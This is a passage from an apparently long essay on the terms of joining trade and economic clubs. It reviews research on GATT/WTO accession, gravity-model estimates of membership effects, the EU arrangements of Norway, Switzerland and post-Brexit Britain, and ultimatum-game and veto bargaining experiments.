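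Counts of commitments are a crude measure because a promise to publish trade laws counts as much as a promise to abolish export duties. The totals also depend on who does the counting. The WTO's guide lists 22 obligations for Bulgaria, not 26.

### Political friends get in faster

Davis and Wilf followed 144 states from 1948 or independence until 2014 and recorded how long each took to apply to GATT or the WTO. For 80 states that had to negotiate, they also studied the time from application to membership. They used a Cox model, which estimates how much a characteristic raises or lowers a state's chance of applying or joining in a given year if it has not already done so.

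One measure of political alignment is how similarly a state votes to the United States in the UN General Assembly, on a scale from −100 to 100. Each extra point raised the yearly chance of applying by about 1.3 per cent. Bulgaria scored about −44 in the early 1980s, while Bolivia averaged about −6 between 1948 and 1987. A state that scores higher by that much is about 1.6 times as likely to apply in a given year, and about 1.5 times as likely to complete its talks. Democracies also applied and finished sooner. Openness to trade and dependence on trade with members had no consistent effect.

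Quicker entry and easier terms seem to go together here. States that voted more like the United States cut their tariffs less on joining, faced smaller working parties and made fewer commitments. These are simple correlations, without controls for the size of the applicant's market.

The United States influenced the applications of both South Korea and Iran. South Korea applied in 1966 after being assured that it would not have to liberalise much. The United States withdrew its demands on cars, and South Korea joined the next year after three working party meetings. Iran applied in 1996, but the United States blocked the creation of a working party until 2005. It then gave way, along with Europe, to encourage Iran in talks about its nuclear programme. Some of what a state concedes to join may therefore lie outside trade, and a count of tariff cuts would not include it.

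Davis and Wilf acknowledge that their data can't establish causes. Governments that vote with the United States may differ in other ways that make them want to join. The alignment results hold during and after the Cold War, except that alliances had no clear effect after it ended. But few states applied to the WTO, and those had already stayed out of GATT for a long time.

Delay can itself reduce a country's trade. Davis and Wilf estimate that if China had joined GATT in 1989, three years after it applied, its trade by 2001 might have been more than twice as large as it was. They applied another study's estimates of the yearly gains from membership to China's case, and they call the result illustrative. For trade to be twice as large after those twelve years, membership would have had to add about 6 per cent to it every year. However, China was not a typical member, and the United States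 already charged normal tariffs on its goods.

In the late 1980s, members asked China for only moderate reforms, and the talks were advancing quickly. Members suspended the talks after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 and wanted much more when negotiations resumed in 1992.

### What a concession costs

Tariff cuts and commitments do not show how much a country loses by making them. In *The Balance of Concessions in Trade Agreements*, Beshkar, Chang and Song (2024) estimated this loss for the tariffs of 38 WTO members in each year from 1995 to 2018. They measured a concession as the change in world prices that a tariff cut causes in the other country's favour, multiplied by the quantity traded. They used a model of world trade to simulate what tariffs and prices would be without cooperation.

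The answer depends heavily on what "without cooperation" means. If the alternative is a trade war between each pair of countries, the United States, and later China, suffer large losses from WTO membership on this measure. If the alternative is leaving the WTO, every country gains except the United States between 1998 and 2006. The measure covers only the prices at which countries trade, so a country could lose on it and still gain overall from more trade.

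Beshkar and colleagues also found that China had given the United States less than it received. Bown, Caliendo and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that China had given more than reciprocity required. They used the prices of the early 1990s as their benchmark, while Beshkar and colleagues compared actual prices with what each country could get without an agreement. These are essentially the two baselines in the bargaining model, which measures gains against conditions before the club existed or outside it. Neither study counts promises on investment, courts or other rules, so both leave out much of what was unusual about China's terms.

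### Do strict terms hurt?

Allee and Scalera (2012), in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, divided members into early, automatic and rigorous entrants, using data on all countries from 1950 to 2006. They measured rigour by the length of the talks, the rounds of questions, the number of members able to block entry, and commitments on tariffs and other matters. States that liberalised most to join had the largest increases in trade, especially in the first years of membership. Those that did little or nothing to join gained no trade from membership.

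Part of this result is almost automatic, since a country that cuts its tariffs will usually import more. More trade is also not the same as higher income. Tang and Wei (2008), in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, therefore looked at economic growth. For each developing country that joined GATT or the WTO between 1990 and 2001, they compared the change in its growth with the change in other developing countries' growth over the same period.

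Eighteen of the 25 countries that had to negotiate grew faster just after joining than in the eight years before, compared with only 8 of the 17 former colonies that entered automatically and have data. Tang and Wei estimate that the negotiating countries' faster growth lasted about five years and left their economies permanently 20 per cent larger. The automatic entrants had no clear gain.

One objection is that governments already committed to reform are more likely to apply. Tang and Wei answer it partly by separating the date of application from the date of entry. Growth rose after countries applied, then the increase faded, and growth rose again as they approached membership. Commitment to reform alone would not easily explain the second rise. Tang and Wei also used a statistical correction for hidden differences between members and non-members and found no significant bias, though with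 so few countries the test could miss an important one.

They also found that commitments helped most where governance was poor. This fits the theory that governments use membership to bind their successors, but the finding rests on only 15 countries. Their main measure was again the number of commitments. They counted 147 for China, compared with 82 in Brotto and colleagues' table, and left China out of some estimates as an outlier.

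Later estimates have been larger but have varied. *WTO accession and growth* (Brotto, Jakubik and Piermartini, 2021) extended the analysis to 32 newer members and found that an economy was 30 per cent larger five years after accession. *Commiting to Grow* (2021), a draft by the same economists, used a different method and put the gain at 44 per cent. It also reported a negative long-run effect for low-income countries, but that group included many former colonies that had entered without negotiating.

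The 2024 version, an IMF paper by Brotto and colleagues, covers 150 developing and transition economies from 1951 to 2019. Its main innovation is an index of progress during the talks, measured as the share of members' questions that the applicant has answered so far. Viet Nam answered 3,511 questions in all, 655 of them before its first working party meeting in 1998, so its index that year was about 0.19. The index is based on the assumption that answers accompany reforms, and sometimes they clearly do. After repeated questions about its state monopoly on rice imports, Comoros ended the monopoly by decree in June 2023, before it joined.

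A complete set of answers was associated with growth 2.7 percentage points faster during the talks. The index averaged 0.56, which gives the paper's headline figure of 1.5 points. The 2.7-point estimate is imprecise, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 5.2. The effect was larger for countries with long talks (2.1 points) than for those with short ones (0.5 points), as one would expect if more demanding accessions did more good.

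The weakness is the timing of the applications. These countries' incomes per head fell by an average of 2 per cent a year in the five years before they applied, and rose by an average of 3.1 per cent a year in the five years after. Half of the 32 entrants came out of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia or communist eastern Europe, and many applied during or soon after the slump that followed the end of communism. Their economies would probably have recovered somewhat without the WTO.

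The paper's controls remove permanent differences between countries and shocks common to all 150 economies, but not a slump confined to one group. As a further check, Brotto and colleagues predicted each applicant's progress from that of the nearest other entrant and got similar results. But Latvia's nearest neighbours among the entrants are Estonia and Lithuania, which went through the same slump.

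Other checks are more reassuring. The result holds without the three countries whose growth improved most (Bulgaria, Moldova and Kyrgyzstan) and the three whose growth worsened most. Tang and Wei's sample has a similar problem, since 14 of its 25 countries that negotiated entry were transition economies. They point out that these economies joined almost nine years after their change of regime on average, and that the other entrants also grew significantly faster for about two years. But many of the transition economies also signed agreements with the European Union in the same period, and Tang and Wei concede that they can't easily separate the two effects.

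The 2024 paper estimates that countries grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster after accession than they otherwise would have. A survey it cites puts the effect of developing countries' trade reforms at only 1.0 to 1.5 points. WTO accession usually involves more than trade reform, but a gap this large suggests that the estimate also includes some recovery. However, *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* found that the effects of GATT and the WTO on trade shrank as their membership grew, and eventually became statistically insignificant. Newcomers could still gain from their own reforms even as the average effect of membership fell.

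Extensive reforms during accession do not seem to have generally hurt growth, and they probably helped it. But "strict terms" in these studies mostly means many reforms. No study here estimates the effect of WTO-minus terms separately, and Brotto and colleagues call for research into which reforms matter most. The growth results therefore do little to justify the harshest clauses in China's protocol.

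### The terms that states refused

These studies can cover only the terms that states accepted. Mexico's president broke off nearly complete talks with GATT in 1979 to show independence from the United States, and Mexico did not join until 1986. Data on entrants include the 1986 terms but not the ones Mexico turned down. Other states may never have received an offer. Davis and Wilf note that governments may put off applying if they expect tough negotiations. Seven of the 144 states in their data had not applied by the end of the period covered, and 18 of the 80 negotiating states had not joined.

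Studying only the states that joined can make the terms of entry look easier than they are. Suppose incumbents ask four applicants for concessions of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and no applicant will concede more than 5. Only the first two join. A researcher who studies the members finds an average concession of 3, although the average demand was 5.

Studying only the states that joined can make strict terms look beneficial when they are not. Suppose membership is worth 2, 4 and 12 to three states before concessions. If lenient terms reduce that value by 1, all three join and gain 5 on average. If strict terms reduce it by 5, only the third joins, and it gains 7. The average gain among entrants is higher under strict terms, even though each of the three states is worse off than it would be under lenient terms.

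The bias from states that never join is probably modest for the WTO, because nearly every sizeable economy is now a member. Delay is the bigger problem, since a state can refuse bad terms for ten years and then accept them, or something better, when its circumstances change. Tang and Wei's correction addresses which states join, but not which terms existing members asked for and failed to get. Researchers would need a record of the opening demands to study that, but governments usually keep their bilateral requests confidential.

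## Measuring the cost of staying outside

In the bargaining model, a state concedes more to join a club the worse it would do outside. Economists have spent more than twenty years estimating how much GATT and WTO membership increases trade. Their estimates of how much more two members trade than two similar outsiders range from zero to 140 per cent. The European Union provides another kind of evidence, because Norway and Switzerland chose to stay out and Britain chose to leave.

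### How a gravity model works

Large economies trade more than small ones, and neighbours trade more than distant countries. A gravity model puts numbers on these tendencies and then checks whether members of a club trade more than their size and location would predict. In simplified form:

ln(trade) = a + b × ln(GDP₁ × GDP₂) − c × ln(distance) + m × Both + n × One + other factors

"Both" equals 1 if both countries are members, and "One" equals 1 if exactly one is. Each is 0 otherwise, so the comparison group is pairs of outsiders. Because the equation uses logarithms, a value of 0.2 for m means that two members trade 22 per cent more (e^0.2 − 1) than two otherwise similar outsiders.

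Rose (2002), in *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?*, fitted a model like this to the trade of 178 countries and territories between 1948 and 1999. The other factors included a common language, a land border and a colonial past. The model explained almost two thirds of the variation in trade, and doubling the distance between two countries cut their trade by 54 per cent. With size and distance left out, two GATT members seemed to trade about three and a half times as much as two outsiders. With both included, two members traded 4 per cent less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

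The result, published in a journal in 2004, surprised economists. Rose reported 80 estimates of the effect of joint membership on trade, and 39 of them were negative. The median was about 2 per cent. In the same data, Rose found that the tariff preferences rich countries give to poor ones roughly doubled trade, so the method could detect large effects. Rose called the missing effect of membership an "interesting mystery" and did not conclude that GATT had failed.

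GATT might also have helped outsiders. If members cut their tariffs for everybody, members and outsiders both trade more, and the gap between them doesn't change. Rose conceded that nobody could test this, since there is no record of a world without GATT. Gravity estimates measure only the gap between members and outsiders, so they can't test Gruber's theory.

### Who counts as a member

Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz (2007), in *Institutions in International Relations*, argued that Rose had wrongly counted many countries as outsiders. Members could extend GATT to their colonies, and most did. Newly independent states often went on applying the agreement for years before deciding whether to join. Others took part provisionally, as Japan did from 1953 and Switzerland from 1958. None of these were formal members, but they gave and received the same tariff treatment as members.

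Suppose two participants trade 143 with each other and two true outsiders trade 100. If a third of the pairs classed as outsiders are really participants, that group's average is about 114, and the measured effect of membership falls from 43 per cent to 25 per cent.

Goldstein and colleagues used data from 1946 to 2004, which gave them two years of trade before GATT began. They compared each pair of countries with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything that doesn't change, such as distance. Like Rose, they found almost no effect when they counted only formal members. But when they counted everyone with rights under the agreement, two participants traded about 43 per cent more than two outsiders.

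Two GATT participants traded about 43 per cent more than two outsiders did, and a participant and an outsider traded about 22 per cent more. Joining would therefore raise an outsider's trade with existing members by only about 17 per cent (1.43 divided by 1.22). Some outsiders were already entitled to the same low tariffs under older treaties with members, but this access was less secure because a partner could end the treaty. The figures show no sign that GATT took trade away from outsiders on average, although trade between two outsiders, the baseline, could itself have suffered.

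The estimated benefit of membership for each pair of countries fell from more than 90 per cent in 1948 to 33 per cent by 1970 and 11 per cent by 2000. This decline does not rule out a network effect, in which exclusion costs more as a club grows, because by 2000 an outsider lost the 11 per cent with almost all its trading partners. The late estimates are also shaky because few outsiders were left to compare.

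Japan's experience suggests that a competitive exporter can do well with incomplete rights. When Japan became a full GATT member in 1955, fourteen members used a clause that let them withhold GATT treatment from a newcomer. Goldstein and colleagues at first found that trade was 30 per cent higher where one side had used this clause, a result they did not believe. The effect disappeared when they left out Japan, whose exports had flourished anyway.

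In *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly but Unevenly* (2007), Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei separated countries by how much they had liberalised. Membership greatly increased the trade of rich countries, which had cut their tariffs in successive rounds of talks. Developing countries that had joined GATT without opening their markets gained little, but those that joined the WTO later, on stricter terms, gained more. This agrees with Allee and Scalera's finding that countries that joined through a rigorous process gained the most trade. Goldstein and colleagues disagreed about developing countries, estimating that membership raised trade between two of them by about 33 per cent.

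The two teams also treated overlapping agreements differently. Subramanian and Wei did not count two countries as WTO partners if they had a free trade agreement with each other, reasoning that the deeper agreement made the WTO redundant. Goldstein and colleagues tested this and found that participation raised trade by 55 per cent for pairs with a free trade agreement or colonial ties, and by 43 per cent for pairs with neither.

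### Counting sales at home

Later researchers added controls for each country's overall level of exports and imports in each year, because a country's trade with one partner depends partly on how costly it is to trade with everyone else. They also adopted Poisson estimation, which doesn't take the logarithm of trade and so can include pairs of countries with no trade.

Esteve-Pérez, Gil-Pareja and Llorca-Vivero (2019), in *Does the GATT/WTO promote trade?*, combined all of this for more than 200 countries and territories between 1948 and 2013. They found that membership raised trade by 16 to 18 per cent when they used logarithms, but the effect disappeared when they used the Poisson method, even when they counted colonies and other participants as Goldstein and colleagues had. The Poisson method gives large trade flows more weight. When they instead used trade shares, which give small countries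 more influence on the result, they found signs of a positive effect. Membership may matter more to small traders, and most recent entrants have been small.

These controls can hide the effect of membership, because a new WTO member usually lowers its barriers to nearly all its partners at once. For example, a country might sell 80 at home and 10 to each of two foreign partners before joining, then 70 at home and 15 to each partner afterwards. If a model covers only foreign trade and includes a separate export level for the country each year, that level absorbs the whole increase and the model shows no effect of membership. Including home sales reveals that sales to each partner have risen by 71 per cent relative to sales at home. According to a column on VoxEU, earlier work had missed this shift from domestic to foreign sales.

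*On the trade effects of GATT/WTO membership* (Larch, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) uses data that include domestic sales for 186 countries from 1980 to 2016. It finds that joining raised trade between members by 140 per cent and trade between members and non-members by 72 per cent. If the two figures share a baseline, an outsider that joined would trade about 40 per cent more with existing members.

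Campos, Larch and colleagues (2025), in *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers. On average, the estimates showed two members trading 23 per cent more, and they found no sign that journals had favoured positive results. In their analysis, a study that followed current best practice would find an effect of about 54 per cent if it included home sales, but about 8 per cent if it left them out.

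Campos and colleagues' own estimate was 54 per cent when they did not separate the WTO's effect from the general growth of international trade, and 38 per cent when they did. The first figure may include the effects of cheaper transport, while the second may exclude some of the WTO's effect.

| Study | Years | Home sales included | Extra trade between two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose, main estimate | 1948–1999 | No | −4% (not significant) |
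| Goldstein and colleagues | 1946–2004 | No | 43% |
| Esteve-Pérez and colleagues, Poisson | 1948–2013 | No | None |
| Larch and colleagues | 1980–2016 | Yes | 140% |
| Campos and colleagues | 1948–2019 | Yes | 38% to 54% |

The case for including home sales is good, so joining probably has a substantial positive effect. Its size is much less certain. Larch et al. and Campos et al. used similar methods and had two authors in common, yet one estimate is about three times the other. Countries also tend to join while they are reforming for other reasons, and no gravity model fully separates the effect of joining from the effect of those reforms.

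Felbermayr, Larch and colleagues (2020) went beyond trade and simulated how GATT and the WTO affected welfare. The effects were sizeable for members but relatively small for non-members. This suggests that outsiders mostly missed a benefit and that the club's existence did them little direct harm.

### Do excluded exporters press to join?

According to the domino theory, a trade agreement between two countries leads exporters elsewhere to demand one too. Baldwin and Jaimovich tested this with an index of how exposed each country is to its partners' other agreements. For country A selling to country B, the index is essentially:

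(share of A's exports that go to B) × (share of B's imports that come from countries with free trade agreements with B)

If A sends 30 per cent of its exports to B, and B buys 40 per cent of its imports from countries with which it already has agreements, the index is 0.12. If B then signs an agreement with another country that supplies 20 per cent of its imports, the index rises to 0.18. For a country that sends 5 per cent of its exports to B, the index would rise from 0.02 to 0.03. The theory predicts that A is more likely than this country to ask B for an agreement.

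Baldwin and Jaimovich tested and rejected the hypothesis that agreements among a country's trading partners have no effect on its chance of signing one. A higher index made a new agreement more likely, and in the version published in 2012 they found that this held across different samples, statistical methods and controls.

The published version still found contagion after controlling for the size, similarity and proximity of economies. These controls matter because large, similar and neighbouring economies gain more from free trade with each other, so they may sign agreements at around the same time without influencing one another. The paper also found some evidence that political closeness matters, but none that governments sign regional deals because global talks are too slow.

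A country with several agreements may also find the next one easier because it has experienced negotiators and its exporters have already overcome some political opposition. *Snowballing alongside domino effects on the proliferation of preferential trade agreements* (2025) separates this from the domino effect by examining how a country's existing agreements influence both its own decision to sign another and its partner's.

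The test supports the domino theory's main prediction, but the index measures exposure to discrimination rather than lobbying. A trade ministry could respond to the same exposure without hearing from any exporters. Most of the agreements were also new bilateral deals, in which both governments could shape the text. A country that joins an existing club may face the same pressure to sign but have much less influence over the terms.

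### Norway applies the rules without a vote

Staying outside the European Union can cost more than staying outside the WTO, because the EU removes many barriers besides tariffs. Nagengast, Rios-Avila and Yotov found that the EU's single market raised trade among members for a long time after they joined. Both old and new members benefited, but exports from old members to new ones grew disproportionately.

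Norway's voters rejected membership in 1972 and again in 1994. Since 1994 the country has belonged to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. In return, the three countries adopt the EU's single market laws as these change. Norwegian experts can comment on drafts, but Norway has no vote in the Council and no seats in the European Parliament.

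An official Norwegian review of 2012, *Outside and Inside*, found that Norway had taken on about three quarters of the EU law that applied to a full member. It treated this as a serious democratic problem, but found that the arrangement had worked well economically and had broad support in parliament. A second official review, in 2024, examined the previous ten years and found that cooperation had spread further. It compared Norway's arrangement with those of Switzerland, Britain and Canada without finding a better one.

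Norway has the formal right to refuse a new EU law, but the EU can then suspend the related part of the agreement, and Norwegian companies could lose market access. In 2011 the government announced that it would reject a directive on postal services. A new government dropped the objection in 2013, before Norway had formally used the right.

Norway has fewer obligations than an EU member. It stays out of the EU's farm and fisheries policies and sets its own tariffs on goods from the rest of the world. But Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein agreed to provide about €3.3 billion for poorer EU members for 2021 to 2028, nearly all of it from Norway.

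Association also left gaps in Norway's access. The EU bought Covid-19 vaccines jointly for its members, and Norway got its share because Sweden bought extra doses and resold them. In November 2025 the EU restricted imports of ferroalloys, which steelmakers use, and did not exempt Norway or Iceland. Sweden, which joined in 1995, could vote on such measures, while Norway had to lobby against them. Hungary, which joined later and accepted reduced farm payments, could hold up aid to Ukraine on its own. A late member of the EU therefore has much more say than a close associate, even one as rich as Norway.

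### Switzerland's new package

Swiss voters rejected joining the EEA in December 1992 by 50.3 per cent to 49.7. Switzerland instead negotiated separate agreements with the EU on subjects such as migration, air transport and product standards. Most of these agreements did not require it to adopt later changes in EU law automatically. The EU grew dissatisfied with this and wanted common rules for updating the agreements and settling disputes.

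Switzerland abandoned talks on a framework agreement with the European Union in May 2021. The EU then declined to update the agreement under which each side accepts the other's product testing, and medical devices were the first products affected. Swiss device manufacturers had to appoint representatives inside the EU and relabel their products. Their trade association estimated the cost at 114 million francs initially and 75 million a year afterwards. Switzerland also lost full access to the EU's research programme. The device industry kept exporting, but the EU had shown that it could worsen the terms of staying outside by declining to update an existing agreement.

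Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating a new package in December 2024. Switzerland would adopt new EU rules in the areas covered by the main market agreements, with some exceptions. An arbitration panel would settle disputes, but the EU's Court of Justice would interpret any EU law involved. If Switzerland refused a rule, the EU could take proportionate countermeasures. The package also adds agreements on electricity, food safety and health. Switzerland would pay 350 million francs a year from 2030 to 2036, up from 130 million before that.

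Under the Swiss government's timetable, parliament would begin work on the package in 2026, and a popular vote would follow in 2027 at the earliest. Until then the old market agreements remain in place, although Switzerland has already rejoined the research programme. Under the package, the Union would consult Swiss officials while drafting new rules, and Swiss voters could still reject a rule and accept the countermeasures. After more than thirty years of separate deals, Switzerland has negotiated terms that resemble the EEA's in many of the areas they cover, and it would keep more freedom than Norway elsewhere.

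### What leaving cost Britain

Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, left in January 2020 and left the single market at the end of that year. To estimate the cost of leaving, economists need to know how Britain would have done as a member, so they usually build a comparison group from countries that did not leave.

Researchers using the synthetic control method compare Britain with a weighted mix of other countries whose economies together tracked Britain's before the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. Suppose an equal mix of two countries matched British growth closely until 2016. If the mix then grew by 15 per cent and Britain by 9, Britain's economy would be about 5 per cent smaller than expected (1.09 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.95). John Springford of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, used a mix of the United States, Germany, New Zealand, Norway and Australia and estimated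 the loss at 5.5 per cent by mid-2022.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, estimated that by 2025 Brexit had reduced British output by 6 to 8 per cent, investment by 12 to 18 per cent, and employment and productivity by 3 to 4 per cent each. They compared Britain with other advanced economies, weighted in several ways, and used a large survey of British companies to compare firms that were heavily exposed to the EU with firms that were not.

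The comparison between countries depends on whether the others were a good guide to how Britain would have done after 2016 without Brexit. The pandemic and the energy crisis of 2022 hit some of them harder than others, and the American economy grew unusually fast, which makes Britain look worse in any comparison group that gives the United States a large weight. The survey avoids much of this problem because all the firms in it faced the same British economy. But it can miss losses that affected every firm, and turning differences between firms into a national total requires further assumptions.

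The estimates also measure the cost of leaving, which differs from the cost of never having joined. British companies had spent decades building supply chains around membership, and they postponed investment for years while politicians argued about the terms of departure, so part of the loss came before any trade barrier went up. A country that never joined would have avoided those costs, but it would also have missed the earlier gains from membership.

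A loss of 6 to 8 per cent is large, but it built up over nearly a decade in which the British economy still grew. Norway, helped by oil and gas, and Switzerland, helped by finance and pharmaceuticals, are richer per head than almost every EU member. Exclusion from an economic club is expensive, but a country with other strengths and continued access to the market can withstand it.

Britain has also begun to return to some of the rules it left. In May 2025 it agreed with the Union to work towards a deal on food and agricultural products, so that exporters would face fewer border checks. Britain would follow EU food rules as they change, with a few exceptions, and the Court of Justice would have the final word on what they mean. The Union would consult Britain early on new rules, and Britain would contribute to the costs but have no vote.

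## Laboratory experiments on accepting unequal terms

British voters gave up a European Union membership that economists estimate was worth several per cent of national output. Many cared about other things, such as immigration, so we can't tell from the vote whether people knowingly refuse a deal that would leave them better off. Researchers can test this more directly in a laboratory, because they decide what each side gets from agreeing and from refusing.

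### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, two players have a sum of money to divide, say $100. The proposer suggests a split. If the responder accepts, each gets the suggested amount, but if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment on the game in 1982.

A responder who cares only about money accepts even $1, because the alternative is nothing. A proposer who expects this offers $1 and keeps $99. The responder might threaten to refuse anything below $50 but would not carry out the threat, because once the proposer has offered $1, refusing it means losing $1.

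Real players behave differently. Güth and Kocher (2013) report in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* that proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent on average, and responders almost always accept such offers. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2023) note in *How Do Politicians Bargain?* that responders refuse offers of 20 to 30 per cent about half the time. Even a selfish proposer therefore does better to offer $40 of $100 than $25. The $40 offer leaves the proposer with about $60, while the $25 offer leaves $75 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $37.50 on average.

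The game resembles the last stage of an accession, when the terms are complete and the applicant can only ratify them or stay out. The parliament of Seychelles faced this choice in 2014, and Montenegro now faces it over the European Union's planned safeguards. The game leaves out the years of questions and bilateral talks that come before.

In the standard game, a proposer whose offer is refused loses everything, but a club that fails to admit a small state carries on much as before. Some experiments reproduce this by letting the proposer keep part of its share after a refusal. If the offer is $20 out of $100, a responder in the standard game can give up $20 to deprive the proposer of $80. If the proposer keeps nine tenths of its share after a refusal, the responder gives up $20 to deprive it of only $8. Güth and Kocher report that the ratio between the two losses can be crucial, although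 proposers offer something even when a refusal costs them nothing. A small applicant should probably expect less than the usual 40 to 50 per cent.

Founders may also feel entitled to more because they built the club. In most experiments the researchers give the players the money, so neither player has a better claim to it. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much for their role as responders paid for theirs. Hardly anyone then split the money equally, and responders got about a third.

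### When an alternative improves the deal

In the bargaining model used earlier, a better alternative always gets an applicant better terms. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested a different prediction, that an alternative matters only if the bargainer would leave to take it.

Suppose two equally patient people take turns proposing how to divide $10, and one of them can leave at any time for a fixed sum elsewhere. The conventional method gives that person the fixed sum plus half of what remains. The strategic analysis gives an equal split unless the fixed sum is more than $5, since nobody would leave a deal worth $5 for a smaller sum. If the fixed sum is more than $5, the other person only has to match it.

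| Value of the alternative | Conventional prediction | Strategic prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $2 | $6 | $5 |
| $4 | $7 | $5 |
| $6 | $8 | $6 |

Binmore and colleagues found that the strategic prediction performed well against the conventional one.

This changes how much a rival club can help an applicant. In the earlier example, the applicant ended up with 7 after its concession, and a rival club worth 6 raised this to 8, assuming the applicant could enjoy the rival's benefits while it negotiated. If it had to end the talks to join the rival, a club worth 6 should make no difference, because the applicant would not give up 7 for 6. The harm founders do by excluding a state still counts in full, since the applicant bears it for as long as the talks last.

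A later experiment, however, largely contradicted the theory's predictions. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the players' alternatives together with the cost of delay, the risk that talks would end and who moved first. Players without an alternative demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour still tended to differ between conditions in the direction the theory implied, so the theory may be better at predicting what helps an applicant than how much it helps.

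Güth and Kocher note that when several proposers compete for one responder, the responder gets almost the whole sum. An applicant would therefore gain far more from two clubs competing to admit it than from a second-best club that was willing to admit it but made no competing offer.

### Refusing a year's income

Most ultimatum games involve small sums, so a student who refuses $2 to punish a stingy proposer gives up very little. Experiments with larger stakes before 2011 had mixed results. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* describes an Indonesian experiment in which Lisa Cameron raised the stakes 40-fold and the offers did not change, and another in which a 50-fold increase lowered the smallest offer that people would accept.

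Refusals of low offers are hard to study at high stakes because proposers seldom make low offers. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, addressed this by telling proposers that the rational choice was the smallest possible positive offer. They ran the experiment in Indian villages with stakes ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The highest stake (about $410) was slightly more than an average year's income in the area. Almost all the offers were below 30 per cent of the stake.

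When the sum being divided was about a month's income, responders refused more than a quarter of the offers. When it was a year's income, they refused one out of 24, according to a summary of the experiment, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015). Proposers also offered a smaller percentage as the stakes rose, though the amounts in rupees were larger. With only 24 games at the top level, the true refusal rate could be up to about 20 per cent, but the drop is still striking. Refusing a 20 per cent offer at that level meant giving up about ten weeks' income to punish a greedy proposer.

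### Refusals by experienced negotiators

Villagers bargaining over a year's income may be a poor guide to diplomats. LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, recruited 102 Americans with an average of 21 years' experience. Of these, 67 came from government, including former members of Congress, 27 were senior company strategists, and eight worked for think tanks or other non-profit organisations. They divided a $100 prize, as did 132 students and 1,007 people recruited through an online labour market. Each participant made an offer and also stated the lowest offer he or she would accept. The averages, from LeVeck and colleagues' appendix, were these:

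| Group | Offer | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| Students | $38.70 | $24.51 |
| Online workers | $42.95 | $26.76 |
| Policy and business elites | $43.05 | $30.64 |

The elites demanded about $6 more than the students did. This is odd, because they were also more patient and better at strategic reasoning, and in every group people with those traits demanded less. LeVeck and colleagues' best explanation is experience, since elites with longer careers demanded more. Age could also explain this, since it rises with experience, but it mattered much less among the online workers. A doubling of age went with an estimated increase of about $17 in what an elite participant demanded, but only about $3 for an online worker.

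Experience might lead people to demand more in two ways. Proposers who don't know what responders will accept tend to play safe and offer nearly half. This rewards responders who hold out, and other people then copy those responders. Alternatively, people who accept poor deals may be less likely to reach senior positions. Repetition has a similar effect in the laboratory. In one experiment that Güth and Kocher describe, participants played 100 rounds against changing strangers, and offers and demands quickly settled at equal shares.

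These results don't contradict the Indian ones, because refusing cost the elites little. The researchers paid out on only one game, drawn at random from all those played, so turning down $25 cost an elite participant well under a dollar on average. The elites may dislike poor offers more than students do but still accept them when refusing would cost them a lot.

Refusing the terms can be very expensive for a country. Bloom and colleagues attributed to Brexit a loss of 6 to 8 per cent of the economy, which is three or four weeks' income every year. But a minister who refuses does not personally lose that money and may gain politically from standing up to foreigners. When Mexico's president turned down GATT membership to show independence from the United States, other Mexicans bore most of the cost. The decision therefore depends partly on the leader's own stakes, which can be small even when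 the country's are enormous.

Waiting probably makes people more likely to accept unequal terms. In an experiment by Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel, responders who had to wait before answering refused fewer low offers. WTO accession usually takes years, which gives a government time for its indignation to fade.

Whether people accept unequal terms also depends on who offers them. Sheffer and colleagues had 1,109 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States play the game. The sum, 1,000 euros, dollars or francs, was imaginary because paying politicians is ethically doubtful and may be illegal in some places. The politicians offered more to members and supporters of their own party than to those of a rival party, and demanded less from them. The difference was about half as large when they bargained with fellow politicians as when they bargained with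 citizens. The larger offers resemble Davis and Wilf's finding that states politically closer to the United States joined GATT or the WTO on easier terms. The lower demands suggest that an applicant may also accept terms from an ally that it would refuse from a rival.

### What a veto is worth

A latecomer that accepts poor terms may hope to recover some of its losses once it can vote. How much it recovers depends on whether it has a veto. *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter 2010) compared committees with and without a veto player. Each time a proposal failed, the money shrank by 50 per cent in urgent committees and by 5 per cent in the others (Sung 2007, dissertation abstract).

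A committee of three shows why the speed of shrinking matters. Suppose it decides by majority, one member has a veto, and chance picks who proposes in each round. Let d be the fraction of the money left after a failed proposal, v the share that the veto player can expect and w the share that each of the others can expect. A proposer needs one partner and must offer that partner what it could expect by waiting. The veto player can choose either of the others, while they always need the veto player. So

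v = ⅓(1 − dw) + ⅔dv

and since v + 2w = 1,

v = (2 − d) / (6 − 5d)

If all three care only about money, this gives:

| | Money shrinks by 50% | Money shrinks by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Veto player's expected share | 43% | 84% |
| Each other member's expected share | 29% | 8% |
| Veto player's share when it proposes | 86% | 92% |
| Another member's share when it proposes | 79% | 20% |

A veto is most valuable when delay does little harm to the player who holds it, because that player can then keep rejecting proposals. An EU member that blocks a candidate is often in this position.

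In the experiment, committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus. Veto power made proposers considerably stronger, and members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the member with one.

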